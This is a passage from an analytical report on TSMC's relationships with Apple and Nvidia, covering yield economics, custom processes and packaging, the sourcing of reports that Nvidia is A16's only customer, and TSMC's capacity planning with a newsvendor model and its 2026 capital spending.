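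SemiAnalysis also estimates that Apple has taken more than half of the launch volume on every node since 20 nanometers, and nearly all of it on some. The firm concludes that Apple "effectively funded the yield learning curve". Engineers find defects by processing wafers, so a customer that orders huge numbers of them early pays for much of that learning. But TSMC paid for some of it too. Lora Ho said that the new process had lowered the company's gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2014, and that it would take eight quarters to become as profitable as the rest of the business. How the two companies divided the cost of faulty chips is not public.

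In return, Apple got to use new processes first. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Apple also placed hundreds of engineers at TSMC's headquarters, where they helped develop the PDKs, and TSMC would adjust a kit if Apple needed a particular kind of transistor. TSMC has never confirmed this in such detail. In July 2014, however, it said that a leading customer planned to tape out a 10-nanometer product before TSMC had finished qualifying the process, which would be hard without very close cooperation.

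TSMC also timed its nodes to suit the iPhone. A phone that goes on sale in September needs processors in volume by early summer, so a node ready in autumn is a year late for Apple. This made delays more harmful to both companies. Williams explained that Apple puts all its energy into each new product and can't arrange a second supplier at the volumes it needs. Apple would have had no backup if TSMC had failed with the A8.

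Apple grew more dependent on TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that by the early 2020s, redesigning and requalifying its chips for another foundry would have cost Apple $2–5 billion and led to two or three years of weaker products. Going first also meant using the least mature version of a process. Apple's first 3-nanometer chips used the original N3, known as N3B. Apple then moved to N3E, which was cheaper and had better yields but was slightly less dense.

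Apple mattered a great deal to TSMC's growth, but TSMC was already expanding before Apple became a customer. Some accounts say that Apple made TSMC what it is today, and SemiAnalysis argues that TSMC could not have afforded to develop new nodes so quickly without the iPhone. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* calculates that TSMC's sales would have fallen in 2018 without the growth in Apple's purchases. However, when Chang returned as chief executive in 2009, he fixed research spending at 8% of revenue, and he more than doubled capital spending the next year, before the dinner with Williams. This spending paid for the 28-nanometer process, which was still TSMC's largest in mid-2014, at 37% of revenue.

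### Why phone chips went first

Phone processors suit a new process partly because they are small. In the yield formula introduced earlier, Y = e^(−A·D), the die area A is multiplied by the defect density D, so a high defect density reduces yield far more for a large die than for a small one. Apple's phone processors have mostly been around 1 square centimeter. The table compares a chip of that size with an AI die of 8 square centimeters, with D in defects per square centimeter.

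| Chip | Yield at D = 0.5 | Yield at D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 61% | 90% |
| AI die, 8 cm², no defects allowed | 2% | 45% |
| AI die, 8 cm², one of eight blocks may be faulty | 11% | 83% |

If a wafer costs the same at both stages, waiting for defects to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the phone chip designer's cost per working chip by about a third. That saving might not justify missing a year's iPhone. The same wait would cut the AI die designer's cost per working die by 96% if every part of the die had to work.

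But AI processors contain many copies of the same circuit, so their designers can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The last row of the table shows a simple case, in which the die consists of eight equal blocks and remains usable if at least seven work. If p is the yield of one block, the yield of the die is

p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all eight blocks work, and the second is the chance that exactly one fails. Real processors have many more blocks, so they lose less performance for each one they switch off. Switching off defective blocks makes an early start possible for a large chip, but at 11% it would still be very expensive. A defect in a part that has no spare copy can also ruin the whole die.

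AI chip designers have therefore tended to wait. Kundojjala and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, AI accelerators were mostly still one node behind the leading edge. By the time AI chip designers moved to a process, Apple's orders had helped TSMC reduce its defects.

### How much of Apple's lead came from the process?

Apple's phone processors were often ahead of those in competing phones, and using each new node first was one reason, but the advantage it gave was limited. TSMC's *Market/Business Summary* for 2015 said that the company's 7-nanometer process would be about 15–20% faster than its 10-nanometer process, or use 35–40% less power. A competitor with an identical design on the older process would have been behind by roughly that much until it moved to 7 nanometers. Any larger or longer-lasting lead must have had other causes.

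A newer process also fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC's 10-nanometer process had 2.1 times the gate density of its 16-nanometer process. Apple could use the extra transistors for larger processor cores and more on-chip memory, making its chips faster than the process figures alone would suggest. But that gain also depended on Apple's design choices. In 2020, Apple released cores that could decode eight instructions at once. Kundojjala and colleagues say competitors didn't match this until 2024, although they could buy equally advanced wafers long before then. They also point to Apple's larger shared cache, its custom power-management chips, and its practice of designing the phone's cooling together with the processor.

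The timing also suggests that design mattered a lot. SemiAnalysis dates Apple's run of industry firsts from 2013, a year before the A8. Samsung made Apple's 2013 processor, the A7, which was the first 64-bit chip in a smartphone. In 2015, Apple sold the iPhone 6s with versions of the A9 from both Samsung and TSMC. Apple said battery life differed by only 2–3% between phones, so in that generation it hardly mattered which foundry made the chip. But both versions used new FinFET processes, so the comparison can't show how much Apple would have lost by staying on an older node.

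Competitors have since narrowed the gap. Qualcomm did so with cores designed by a team that came largely from Apple, which again suggests that design was important. But the newer process may have helped too, because Qualcomm's first phone chip with those cores, in October 2024, was also its first on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, about a year after Apple's.

The process probably made more difference in laptops. When Apple replaced Intel's processors in the Mac in 2020, it used TSMC's 5-nanometer process, while Intel was struggling to move its own factories to a new generation. Qualcomm could catch up with Apple's process by ordering from TSMC, even if a year later, but Intel made its main processors in its own factories, so it had to fix its manufacturing or become a TSMC customer.

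## How much say does Nvidia have over TSMC's processes?

For about a decade, Apple was the only customer whose orders could pay for a new TSMC process. Kundojjala and colleagues now count two such "anchor tenants", Apple and Nvidia. But Nvidia has only been that large a customer since about 2023, and TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a process and bring it to high volume. TSMC therefore began developing most of the processes it sells today when Nvidia was a much less important customer.

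Nvidia could influence a process by getting TSMC to change what the process does or when it is ready, or by using it before anyone else. News reports tend not to distinguish between these, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Nvidia has certainly obtained its own versions of existing processes, and its orders have pushed TSMC's packaging toward larger and more complex designs. AI chip designers as a group seem to have sped up A16. The best-known claim, that Nvidia is A16's only customer, comes from unnamed sources, and as of December 2026 neither company appears to have confirmed it.

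### Custom versions of existing processes

Nvidia has used processes with its own initial in the name for years. Its 2017 data-center processor, Volta, used 12FFN, a version of TSMC's 12-nanometer process in which the last letter stands for Nvidia. Hopper followed on 4N in 2022 and Blackwell on 4NP in 2024. Nvidia didn't need a special relationship with TSMC to get this treatment, since Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's 2020 graphics cards on 8N, a process Nvidia also described as customized.

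Nvidia has not published a specification for 4N, so outsiders don't know exactly how it differs from TSMC's standard N5 and N4. A foundry can adapt a finished process to one customer in several ways. It can offer transistors that switch at a lower voltage, which makes them faster but leakier. It can thicken some metal layers so they carry more current, or adjust process steps to raise the yield of one layout. Such changes can be worth a lot on a chip that sells in the millions, but they don't change the type of transistor or the lithography.

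Transistor counts give a rough idea of how much Nvidia gained between two of these versions, both in the 5-nanometer family. Hopper has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or about 98 million per square millimeter. Each Blackwell die has 104 billion on at most 858 square millimeters, the largest area one exposure can print. That is at least 121 million per square millimeter, or 23% more. Not all of the increase came from the process, because density also depends on how a designer divides the area between logic, memory and other circuits.

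This kind of customization comes late. 4N appeared about two years after N5 entered volume production, long after TSMC had fixed the transistor and the main design rules. According to SemiAnalysis, Apple's engineers, by contrast, were working on the design kits before a process launched.

### Larger packages

Nvidia's influence is easier to see in packaging, although Nvidia didn't start CoWoS. The first customer was Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips that wanted to join several smaller dies into one large product. Nvidia began using CoWoS in 2016 for its P100 processor, to put high-bandwidth memory next to the GPU.

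Nvidia's Blackwell, with two dies near the maximum size and eight memory stacks, needed a larger interposer than the existing version of CoWoS could easily provide. A single piece of silicon that big is fragile and expensive, so CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges instead. Blackwell was the first product to use CoWoS-L in high volume. In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was moving mostly to CoWoS-L and that TSMC would convert older CoWoS-S lines to make it. Kundojjala and colleagues see the same influence in TSMC's spending, which they describe as split between smaller transistors for Apple and denser packaging for Nvidia.

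Much less is public about who did the engineering. TSMC developed the method, but a package this complex has to suit the chips inside it, so the two companies must have worked closely together. Going first caused problems for Nvidia, which said in August 2024 that it had changed one of Blackwell's masks to improve yield. Huang later said that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault and that TSMC had helped it recover.

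The next step is to stack processor dies. heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to do this in Feynman, the generation due in 2028. Manufacturers have so far stacked mainly memory on processors, because memory gives off little heat. Two stacked GPU dies are much harder to cool, and heise expects that Feynman could draw more than 2,000 watts.

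In August 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), citing supply-chain sources, reported that TSMC had planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 for SoIC, its stacking method, and was now aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2027. The site's reasons included an earlier production schedule for Feynman and demand from AMD and others. Because the two targets are a year apart, we can't tell from them how much capacity TSMC added for Nvidia. AMD has sold processors with stacked cache memory since 2022, so with SoIC, as with CoWoS, another customer used the technology first and Nvidia is now helping to make it a much larger business.

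### Nvidia's lithography software

Nvidia is also one of TSMC's suppliers. The patterns on a chip are so fine that light blurs them on the way from the mask to the wafer. Engineers compensate by distorting the pattern on the mask in the opposite direction, for example by adding small extensions at its corners. Computing these corrections for a whole chip can take tens of millions of processor hours.

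In March 2023, Nvidia introduced cuLitho, a software library that runs these calculations on its GPUs. It developed the library with TSMC, ASML and Synopsys, a maker of chip design software. A year later, Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho into production, and said that 350 systems with Hopper GPUs could do the work of 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. Faster calculation shortens the wait for a corrected mask. It also makes it more practical to use curved mask shapes, which print more accurately but take far more computing.

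TSMC can use the software on masks for AMD's or Apple's chips as well as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's chips get no obvious priority from it. Nvidia does gain a customer for its GPUs, and its engineers come to understand a part of TSMC's work that few chip designers see. That knowledge may make technical discussions easier, but influencing how TSMC calculates masks is very different from influencing which processes it develops.

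### Did TSMC design A16 for Nvidia?

A16 is the first process on the roadmap that looks like something Nvidia could have requested. Its backside power delivery helps most in large chips that draw a lot of current. At 2,000 watts, Feynman would draw twice the current of a 1,000-watt processor at the same voltage. The power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the same wiring would lose four times as much power.

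Hutcheson (2026), in *Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, ties the two-track roadmap to TSMC's two largest customers. He says cost and power limit phone chips, while performance and heat limit AI chips. Kundojjala and colleagues say that TSMC designed A16 for HPC, that phones will skip it, and that Nvidia benefits disproportionately. Both sources infer TSMC's reasons from the result, and neither reports that TSMC carried out a request from Nvidia.

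TSMC describes A16's purpose more broadly. On the October 2025 earnings call, Wei called it the best solution for HPC products with complex signal wiring and dense power networks, according to 鉅亨網 (2025). That description fits a Feynman GPU, but also an AMD server processor or an AI chip that Google or Amazon designs for its own data centers.

The dates also make it less likely that TSMC developed A16 for Nvidia. In mid-2023, TSMC was already telling investors about a version of N2 with backside power, which it called best suited to HPC and planned to produce in 2026. It later moved backside power to a separate process, A16. If A16 took the five to seven years that Wei gives for A14, TSMC began work on it between 2019 and 2022. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, Nvidia still earned more from gaming than from data centers, and Samsung was making most of Nvidia's new gaming chips.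 Intel announced its own version of backside power in 2021, which gave TSMC another reason to develop it.

A16's compatibility with N2 supports the same conclusion. According to a Liberty Times report summarized in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026), TSMC brings power straight to each transistor through vertical contacts from the back, while changing the gates and standard cells on the front as little as possible. This makes it easier to move an existing N2 design to A16. If Nvidia's GPUs go straight from N3 to A16, as several reports say, Nvidia would benefit less than most customers because it would have fewer N2 circuits to reuse.

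A16 therefore looks like a process for HPC customers in general that happens to suit Nvidia especially well. Nvidia may have influenced details that TSMC settled later, such as how much current the backside wiring can carry, but neither company has said so.

### A16's date and Nvidia's product schedule

The clearest public statement that customers affected A16's timing came from Kevin Zhang, TSMC's head of business development. When TSMC announced the process in April 2024, he told reporters that the company had developed it faster than expected because of demand from AI chip companies, but he didn't name any.

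TSMC first planned to produce A16 in the second half of 2026, and Wei repeated that date in October 2025. Six months later, the roadmap showed 2027. Zhang told Tom's Hardware that A16 would still be ready in 2026 and that the later date reflected customers' schedules. TSMC might well prefer this explanation to admitting a delay, but the Liberty Times report of August 2026 supports Zhang. It said that TSMC had finished developing and verifying A16 and would begin volume production in the fourth quarter. Both dates can be right if the first wafers start late in 2026 and customers order large quantities only in 2027.

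Nvidia's schedule fits A16's later date. Rubin, which began production in 2026, uses the N3 family, so Nvidia didn't need A16 that year. According to a DigiTimes report relayed by TweakTown, Nvidia aims to produce and release Feynman on A16 in the second half of 2028. Large wafer orders from late 2027 would leave time to improve the yield, package the chips and build them into servers. If a big customer had wanted to sell A16 chips in 2026, TSMC would have had a strong reason to keep the original date.

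The two-year interval between TSMC's HPC processes also matches Nvidia's schedule. Hopper came out in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, with Feynman due in 2028. If Nvidia keeps to this schedule, A16 in 2027 and A12 in 2029 would each arrive about a year before a new Nvidia generation. TSMC once timed its processes to the iPhone in a similar way. But a two-year interval also suits any designer that has to redo a large chip for a new process, and TSMC has not publicly linked the interval to Nvidia.

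So customers probably determined when A16 would reach high volume, and Nvidia may have been the most important of them. That is a weaker kind of influence than Apple had with 20 nanometers, when TSMC delayed another process to meet Apple's needs.

### Where the "only A16 customer" story came from

The story began in September 2025 with Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper that cited unnamed sources. Two articles that cited the newspaper differed in how certain they were. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be Among the First to Adopt TSMC A16* (2025) reported that Nvidia was considering A16 for Feynman and might be among the first to adopt it, partly to counter AMD's early move to N2. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* stated that Nvidia "will be the first customer".

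The claim that Nvidia was the only A16 customer at that point came a few weeks later from South Korea's EBN News, which cited industry sources. EBN also reported that the two companies were testing the process together and that Apple had not yet begun talks about using A16 for its phone processors. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be TSMC's Only A16 Customer So Far* relayed the report in English and kept the qualification "so far".

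Other outlets then repeated the claim. Chen and Strom, in *Nvidia emerges as TSMC's first A16 customer* for DigiTimes, attributed the joint testing to "reports" and said that Nvidia was poised to become the first adopter. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC's Bleeding-Edge A16 Process*, cited DigiTimes. The five articles lead back to two newspapers and an unknown number of people, who may have been the same for both newspapers.

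In the roadmap passage of his March 2026 keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, Huang listed Feynman's new GPU, a processor called Rosa, new networking chips and optical connections, but named no process or foundry (NVIDIA, 2026). heise's report on the same roadmap doesn't give a process either. Jon Peddie Research (2026), a firm that follows the graphics chip market, wrote that Huang had confirmed A16 for Feynman at GTC, but the keynote transcript published by NVIDIA doesn't support this.

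TSMC has not named A16's customers. In April, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC does not "play favorites" among customers. The remark doesn't fit well with an exclusive arrangement, although he was talking about scarce capacity and a supplier would hardly say anything else. By October, his prepared remarks no longer mentioned A16. In 张's translation, they cover N2, N3 and A14.

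Even if the Korean report was accurate, it described the situation in autumn 2025, about three years before Feynman. One company has to test a new process first, but others can join later, and no report mentions a contract that keeps them out. Apple's absence proves little, because phone chips don't gain enough from backside power to have given Apple a strong reason to ask for A16.

Rumors from the summer of 2026 complicate this account. TechNews 科技新報's *台積電 2 奈米再添 AI 大客戶？* (2026) relayed talk that Rosa would use TSMC's 2-nanometer family, possibly A16. If Nvidia chose plain N2, it would not be skipping N2 after all. Mujtaba's *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that Intel would package Feynman GPUs and supply some of the wafers. Large processors now consist of several dies, which a designer can order on different processes or even from different foundries,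 so Nvidia may end up using A16 for only part of Feynman.

Nvidia will likely be among the first customers for A16, and quite possibly the largest. The evidence that it has exclusive access to A16 is poor.

### Why Nvidia has used older processes

The reports attracted attention because Nvidia has rarely gone first. Its main data-center processors have typically arrived two to four years after TSMC began volume production of the process family:

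| Generation | Year | Process | Family in volume production since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 2020 | N7 | 2018 |
| Hopper | 2022 | 4N (N5 family) | 2020 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP (N5 family) | 2020 |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3 family | 2022 |
| Feynman | 2028, planned | A16, according to press reports | 2025 for N2; late 2026 or 2027 for A16 itself |

Yield is one reason, since an immature process ruins a much larger share of big dies than of small ones. Another is that Nvidia gets most of its improvement from sources other than the transistors. In 2025, according to TechSpot, Huang put the gain from the new gate-all-around transistors, the type used in N2 and A16, at about 20% and said, "we'll take what we can get". At GTC in 2026, he said that a one-gigawatt data center would produce 350 times as many tokens, the units of text that an AI model generates, as it had two years earlier. That marketing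 figure combines the effects of new chips, memory, networking and software. But if even a small part of it holds up in practice, the 20% from the transistors is small by comparison.

Wafers are too small a cost for older processes to explain Nvidia's high profits as well, contrary to a suggestion by EBN News. Nvidia's operating margin reached 61% in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Commercial Times put Apple's 2-nanometer wafers at nearly $27,000 and Nvidia's version with backside power at more than $30,000. In the earlier example, a wafer holds about 65 AI dies of 8 square centimeters each. If 83% are usable, an extra $3,000 per wafer adds around $55 to the cost of each of the 54 usable dies, while a finished processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

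Low yield would hurt much more. At the 11% yield in the earlier example of an immature process, the same wafer would give only seven usable dies. Each would cost over $4,000, which Nvidia could perhaps afford, but it would have only an eighth as many to sell. That is a strong reason to wait for the process to mature when wafers are scarce.

Several things have changed since Hopper. Nvidia's dies have reached the largest size a scanner can print, so it can't fit more transistors by making them bigger. Many of its customers have a fixed supply of electricity, which makes a 15–20% reduction in power more valuable. AMD is also moving to new processes sooner. Tom's Hardware argues that large GPUs are running into the limits of front-side power wiring, which would make A16 nearly necessary for Nvidia.

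The change may be smaller than the headlines suggest, though. If TSMC finished A16 in 2026, the process will be about two years old when Feynman goes on sale. TSMC also plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, so phones with A14 chips could go on sale at around the same time. Nvidia would be the first to use A16, but A14 would be the newer process. A16 would not necessarily be worse for Nvidia's purposes, because A14 has no backside power.

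### AMD on N2 and Apple on A14

AMD is the publicly confirmed early HPC customer for N2. In April 2025, AMD announced that its next server processor, code-named Venice, was the first HPC product to be taped out and running on N2. In the same announcement, Wei called AMD a lead HPC customer for the process. AMD also chose 2-nanometer dies for the AI accelerators it planned to launch in 2026. TSMC has made no comparable statement about Nvidia and A16. AMD is a much smaller customer than Nvidia, so size alone doesn't decide who uses a new process first. A company that splits its processors into smaller dies, as AMD does, loses fewer dies to defects and can start using a process sooner.

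A14 is even harder to call Nvidia's process, because TSMC designed it for phones as well as HPC. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple will take 67% of A14, its largest share of any node since N3, compared with 48% of the N2 family, including A16. They think Apple's share falls on N2 because A16 suits other customers, and recovers on A14 because phones can use it.

The forecast comes from a private model, dates from January 2026, and is hard to reconcile with what TSMC has told investors since. Wei expects the A14 family to become larger than N2. If Apple's share rises from 48% to 67% of a family at least as large, Apple would have to buy about 40% more wafers than before. New kinds of Apple chips could account for some of the increase, but phone sales grow slowly. Meanwhile, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from above 30% in April to about 44% in October, mainly because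 of AI. Apple may well be the largest customer for A14, especially in its first year, without reaching a two-thirds share.

Buying a share of TSMC's wafers also doesn't by itself give a customer a say in how its processes are designed. TSMC made its basic choices for A14 early in the decade, when Apple was by far its largest customer. Nvidia's much larger orders since 2023 could have affected processes that TSMC began developing after that. Each process takes five to seven years to reach high volume, so these would do so between 2028 and 2030. One decision from this period, the plan to move to 12-inch masks, does favor companies like Nvidia, since phone chips are small enough not to need them.

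## How does TSMC decide how much capacity to build?

Chip designers have more direct influence over TSMC's capacity than over its processes, because TSMC plans its fabs around what they expect to buy. TSMC has to plan capacity years ahead too. Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A fab started at the end of 2026 would reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Designers may want fewer chips by then, but TSMC will already have paid for the building and the machines.

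### How TSMC checks its customers' forecasts

TSMC says it assesses demand both "bottom-up" and "top-down". It doesn't publish the calculations, but the terms have fairly standard meanings. A bottom-up forecast adds together what each customer expects to need for each product. A top-down forecast starts from demand across the whole market, such as the amount of computing that AI services will require, and converts that into a number of wafers. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei said that TSMC now begins working with customers at least two to three years in advance.

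TSMC can't plan capacity only by adding up the numbers its customers give it. On the company's July call, Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive and that they give him aggressive numbers.

Customers' forecasts can add up to more than the market needs even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose the market for AI chips needs 100 wafers and three designers each honestly expect to win half of it. Together they will ask for 150. Cloud companies, which Wei calls his "customers' customers", now also ask TSMC directly for capacity to make the chips they buy. A cloud company that wants more Nvidia processors may be asking for wafers already in Nvidia's forecast, so TSMC could count the same chip twice. And when wafers are scarce, customers have a reason to ask for more than they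 need.

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to all the cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances ("they are very rich"). He also asked whether they would have enough electricity. One told him it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. TSMC also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and found no serious problem.

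By July, TSMC was checking the progress of individual data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks. Wei wanted to be sure customers would install the chips instead of holding them in inventory. According to 张's translation, he said in October that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at data centers in the United States, and that the results so far were good.

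These inspections are better evidence than a forecast because they show that a data center is actually being built. But they mostly confirm demand for the next year or two. A data center under construction in 2026 might need its chips in 2027, well before a fab that TSMC starts in 2026 can make any. For later years, TSMC still depends on the cloud companies' stated plans, and those companies benefit if TSMC builds too much. When asked in January whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said, "I do not know". In July, he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

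### A model of how much to build

Even a carefully checked forecast leaves a range of possible demand, and TSMC has to choose which level to build for. Economists usually analyze this kind of choice with the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let Cu be the profit the foundry loses on each unit of demand it can't serve, and Co the cost of each unit of capacity that stands idle. An extra unit of capacity earns Cu if demand is high enough to use it, and loses Co if it isn't. The foundry should keep building until the expected gain from one more unit equals the expected loss. At that point

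P(demand ≤ capacity) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The left side is the chance that the foundry can serve everyone.

Suppose a wafer sells for 100. The capacity to make it costs 40, whether or not the foundry uses it, and running the machines costs another 20. The foundry loses 100 − 40 − 20 = 40 in profit for each wafer it can't supply, and 40 for each unit of capacity that sits idle. The ratio is 40 / (40 + 40) = 0.5, so the foundry should build enough capacity to meet all demand half the time. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 wafers, it should build capacity for 150.

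The designer loses much more from a shortage. If it earns 300 on the chips from each wafer, a missing wafer costs the two companies 340 together, while an idle unit still costs 40. The ratio rises to 340 / 380, or 0.89, and their best joint capacity is about 189. The foundry won't build that much on its own, because going from 150 to 189 would reduce its expected profit from 5,000 to about 4,380, even though the designer would gain about 3,580.

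So a foundry can decide sensibly for itself and still often leave its customers short of chips. In this example, that happens without either company making a mistake or misleading the other, because the foundry pays for all the idle capacity but gets only a small part of the profit from avoiding a shortage.

The model also gives a rough value for TSMC's inspections. If better information narrows the range of demand from 100–200 to 130–170, the foundry still builds 150, but its expected profit rises from 5,000 to 5,600 because it has less idle capacity and fewer missed sales. It would lose more than that by believing inflated forecasts. If customers' forecasts were all 50% too high and the foundry took them at face value, it would plan for demand of 150–300 and build 225. Actual demand would be at most 200, and expected profit would fall from 5,000 to 3,000.

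### What purchase commitments and prepayments buy

A designer can persuade the foundry to build more by taking on some of the risk. The designer can sign a purchase commitment, which binds it to buy a certain amount, or pay part of the price in advance. If it agrees to forfeit 20 for every reserved unit it doesn't use, an idle unit now costs the foundry only 20. The ratio becomes 40 / 60, or 0.67, and the foundry builds 167 units.

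| Case | Cu | Co | Ratio | Capacity built | Average unmet demand | Average idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry bears all the risk | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 150 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Designer forfeits 20 per unused unit | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 167 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Both companies' profits count | 340 | 40 | 0.89 | 189 | 0.6 | 40.0 |

The foundry's expected profit rises by about 330, and the designer's by about 1,640 even after it pays for unused capacity. To get the foundry to build 189 units, the designer would have to cover about 35 of the 40 that the foundry loses on each idle unit.

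A forfeit also makes forecasts more believable, because the designer has to pay for exaggerating. But it works less well with designers that earn the most per wafer. A designer that earns 300 per wafer and forfeits 20 for each unused one would do best to reserve enough to cover its demand in 94% of possible outcomes, or about 194 wafers in the example. One that earns 40 per wafer, with the same forfeit, would reserve about 167. TSMC would therefore need larger forfeits from an AI chip designer than from a maker of cheap consumer chips to get an equally careful forecast.

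A purchase commitment protects the foundry only as far as the designer is able and willing to pay in a downturn, which is when the foundry would need the money. A prepayment gives the foundry the cash in advance, but protects it only if it can keep some of that cash when the designer cancels, since a fully refundable prepayment is in effect a loan.

TSMC has taken deposits before. In early 2015 it disclosed one of almost $1 billion, equal to roughly a tenth of its capital spending in 2013. Relying on less formal promises is risky. After placing a 20-nanometer order with TSMC, Apple gave Samsung much of its next order while TSMC was still counting on it.

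TSMC doesn't need customers' cash to build fabs today. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to 张. A deposit would mainly protect it against cancellation. On TSMC's July call, Wei talked at length about forecasts and inspections but didn't mention deposits or binding orders, so it is unclear how much of the current expansion's risk TSMC has passed on to its customers.

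TSMC could take on still more risk by helping to finance demand for its customers' chips. Some of those customers have been investing in the companies that buy their AI chips, and an analyst asked whether TSMC might do the same. Wei didn't rule it out, but said TSMC had made no such arrangements so far. If it did, a fall in AI demand could leave it with idle fabs and worthless investments at the same time.

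### The 2026 spending plan

TSMC's capital spending, its investment in buildings and equipment, rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. For 2026, TSMC at first planned to spend $52–56 billion. It raised the plan during the year as it became more optimistic about sales:

| 2026 earnings call | Capital budget for 2026 | Forecast revenue growth for 2026, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
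| April | Toward the top of $52–56 billion | Above 30% |
| July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| October | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

On its October call, TSMC raised its sales forecast but left its capital spending budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. Even the unchanged budget will be hard to reach. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $15.7 billion in its biggest quarter of the year so far. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, acknowledged in October that equipment was in tight supply.

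Wei attributed the July increase mainly to growing demand and pressure from customers, and partly to rising equipment prices. So some of the extra $8 billion pays for the same machines at higher prices. Morningstar, an investment research firm, saw the increase as a response to the cloud companies' larger budgets for 2027. That is plausible if TSMC spends much of the money on equipment for buildings that are finished or nearly so, because a completely new fab would come too late for 2027.

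Newer processes also need more equipment for the same output. Huang said in January that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more to build for N2 than for N3, and will cost still more for A14. In the model, a higher capacity cost reduces the profit on each wafer sold and increases the loss on each idle unit, so the foundry builds less. If that cost rises from 40 to 50 and nothing else changes, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the foundry builds about 138 instead of 150. The wafer price would have to rise from 100 to 120 to bring capacity back to 150.

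TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of the budget on advanced processes, about 10% on specialty processes, and 10–20% on packaging, testing, masks and other items. It keeps the last range wide on purpose. Wei said that TSMC moves money to whichever stage is holding up production, and that some customers' products now need so much testing that testers, among other things, had run short.

Huang declined to give figures for later years, but he expects spending in 2026–2028 to be well above the $101 billion of the previous three years. Analysts expect spending to rise again in 2027. 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei gave no firm schedule, saying it would depend on the market and customers' demand, so TSMC has room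 to slow down.

TSMC can keep other decisions open for a while too. In January, it was already building its second fab in Japan but said the choice of process would depend on customers and the market. In April, it chose 3-nanometer. Constructing the building commits TSMC to a site and an amount of floor space, but the company can wait for better information before it orders all the equipment, which differs by process.

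### Why TSMC is still adding capacity at 3 nanometers

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its target. Culpium calls TSMC's business model "a little quirky" because the company usually leaves older fabs running as they are and builds new ones for new technology. TSMC can then keep using equipment long after writing off its cost. Huang said in April that gross margins on older nodes are generally very high once their equipment is fully depreciated.

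Adding capacity late in a node's life is much less attractive, because customers may move to a newer process before the equipment has earned back its cost. In the example, capacity cost the foundry 40 per wafer. If customers used a new production line for only half as long, its cost would be spread over half as many wafers, making it 80 per wafer. After running costs of 20, a wafer that sells for 100 would earn nothing.

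TSMC made an exception for N3 in April 2026, more than three years after the node entered volume production. Wei announced three more 3-nanometer fabs, and when an analyst asked which products justified them, he said AI and other high-performance computing. In October, he added a fourth fab, in Tainan, and moved the Arizona date forward slightly, as Zhang's translation shows.

| 3-nanometer fab | Announced for N3 expansion | Planned volume production |
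|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | April 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second fab in Japan | April 2026 | 2028 |
| Another new fab in Tainan | October 2026 | First half of 2028 |

The first three dates are sooner than one would expect if construction takes two to three years. By January, TSMC had already finished the Arizona building and started the one in Japan. It must also have begun the first Tainan fab well before April, unless it has found a much faster way to build. So TSMC could add N3 capacity fairly quickly because it had already started the buildings.

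While it waits for these fabs, TSMC is converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers. It also shares equipment among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes and is trying to get more wafers out of every fab. Converting equipment is faster than building a fab, but it reduces capacity for the 5-nanometer family, which Nvidia's Blackwell uses. Equipment that can move between processes is also less risky to buy, because if demand for one process falls, TSMC can use the machines for another. This lowers the cost of an idle unit, Co in the model.

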